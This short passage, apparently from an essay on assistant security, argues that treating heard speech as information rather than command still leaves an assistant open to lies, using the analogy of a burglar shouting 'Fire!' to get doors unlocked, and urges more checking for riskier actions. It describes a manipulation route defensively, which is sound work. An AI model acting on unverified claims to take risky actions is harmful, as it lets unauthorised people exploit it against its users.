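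Treating speech as information does not protect the assistant from lies. If the assistant unlocks the doors whenever it believes there is a fire, a burglar with no authority to give it commands can still get in by shouting "Fire!" through the letterbox. As with commands, riskier actions call for more checking. The assistant can tell the user immediately that somebody has reported a fire, but before unlocking the doors it should check a smoke sensor or ask the user.
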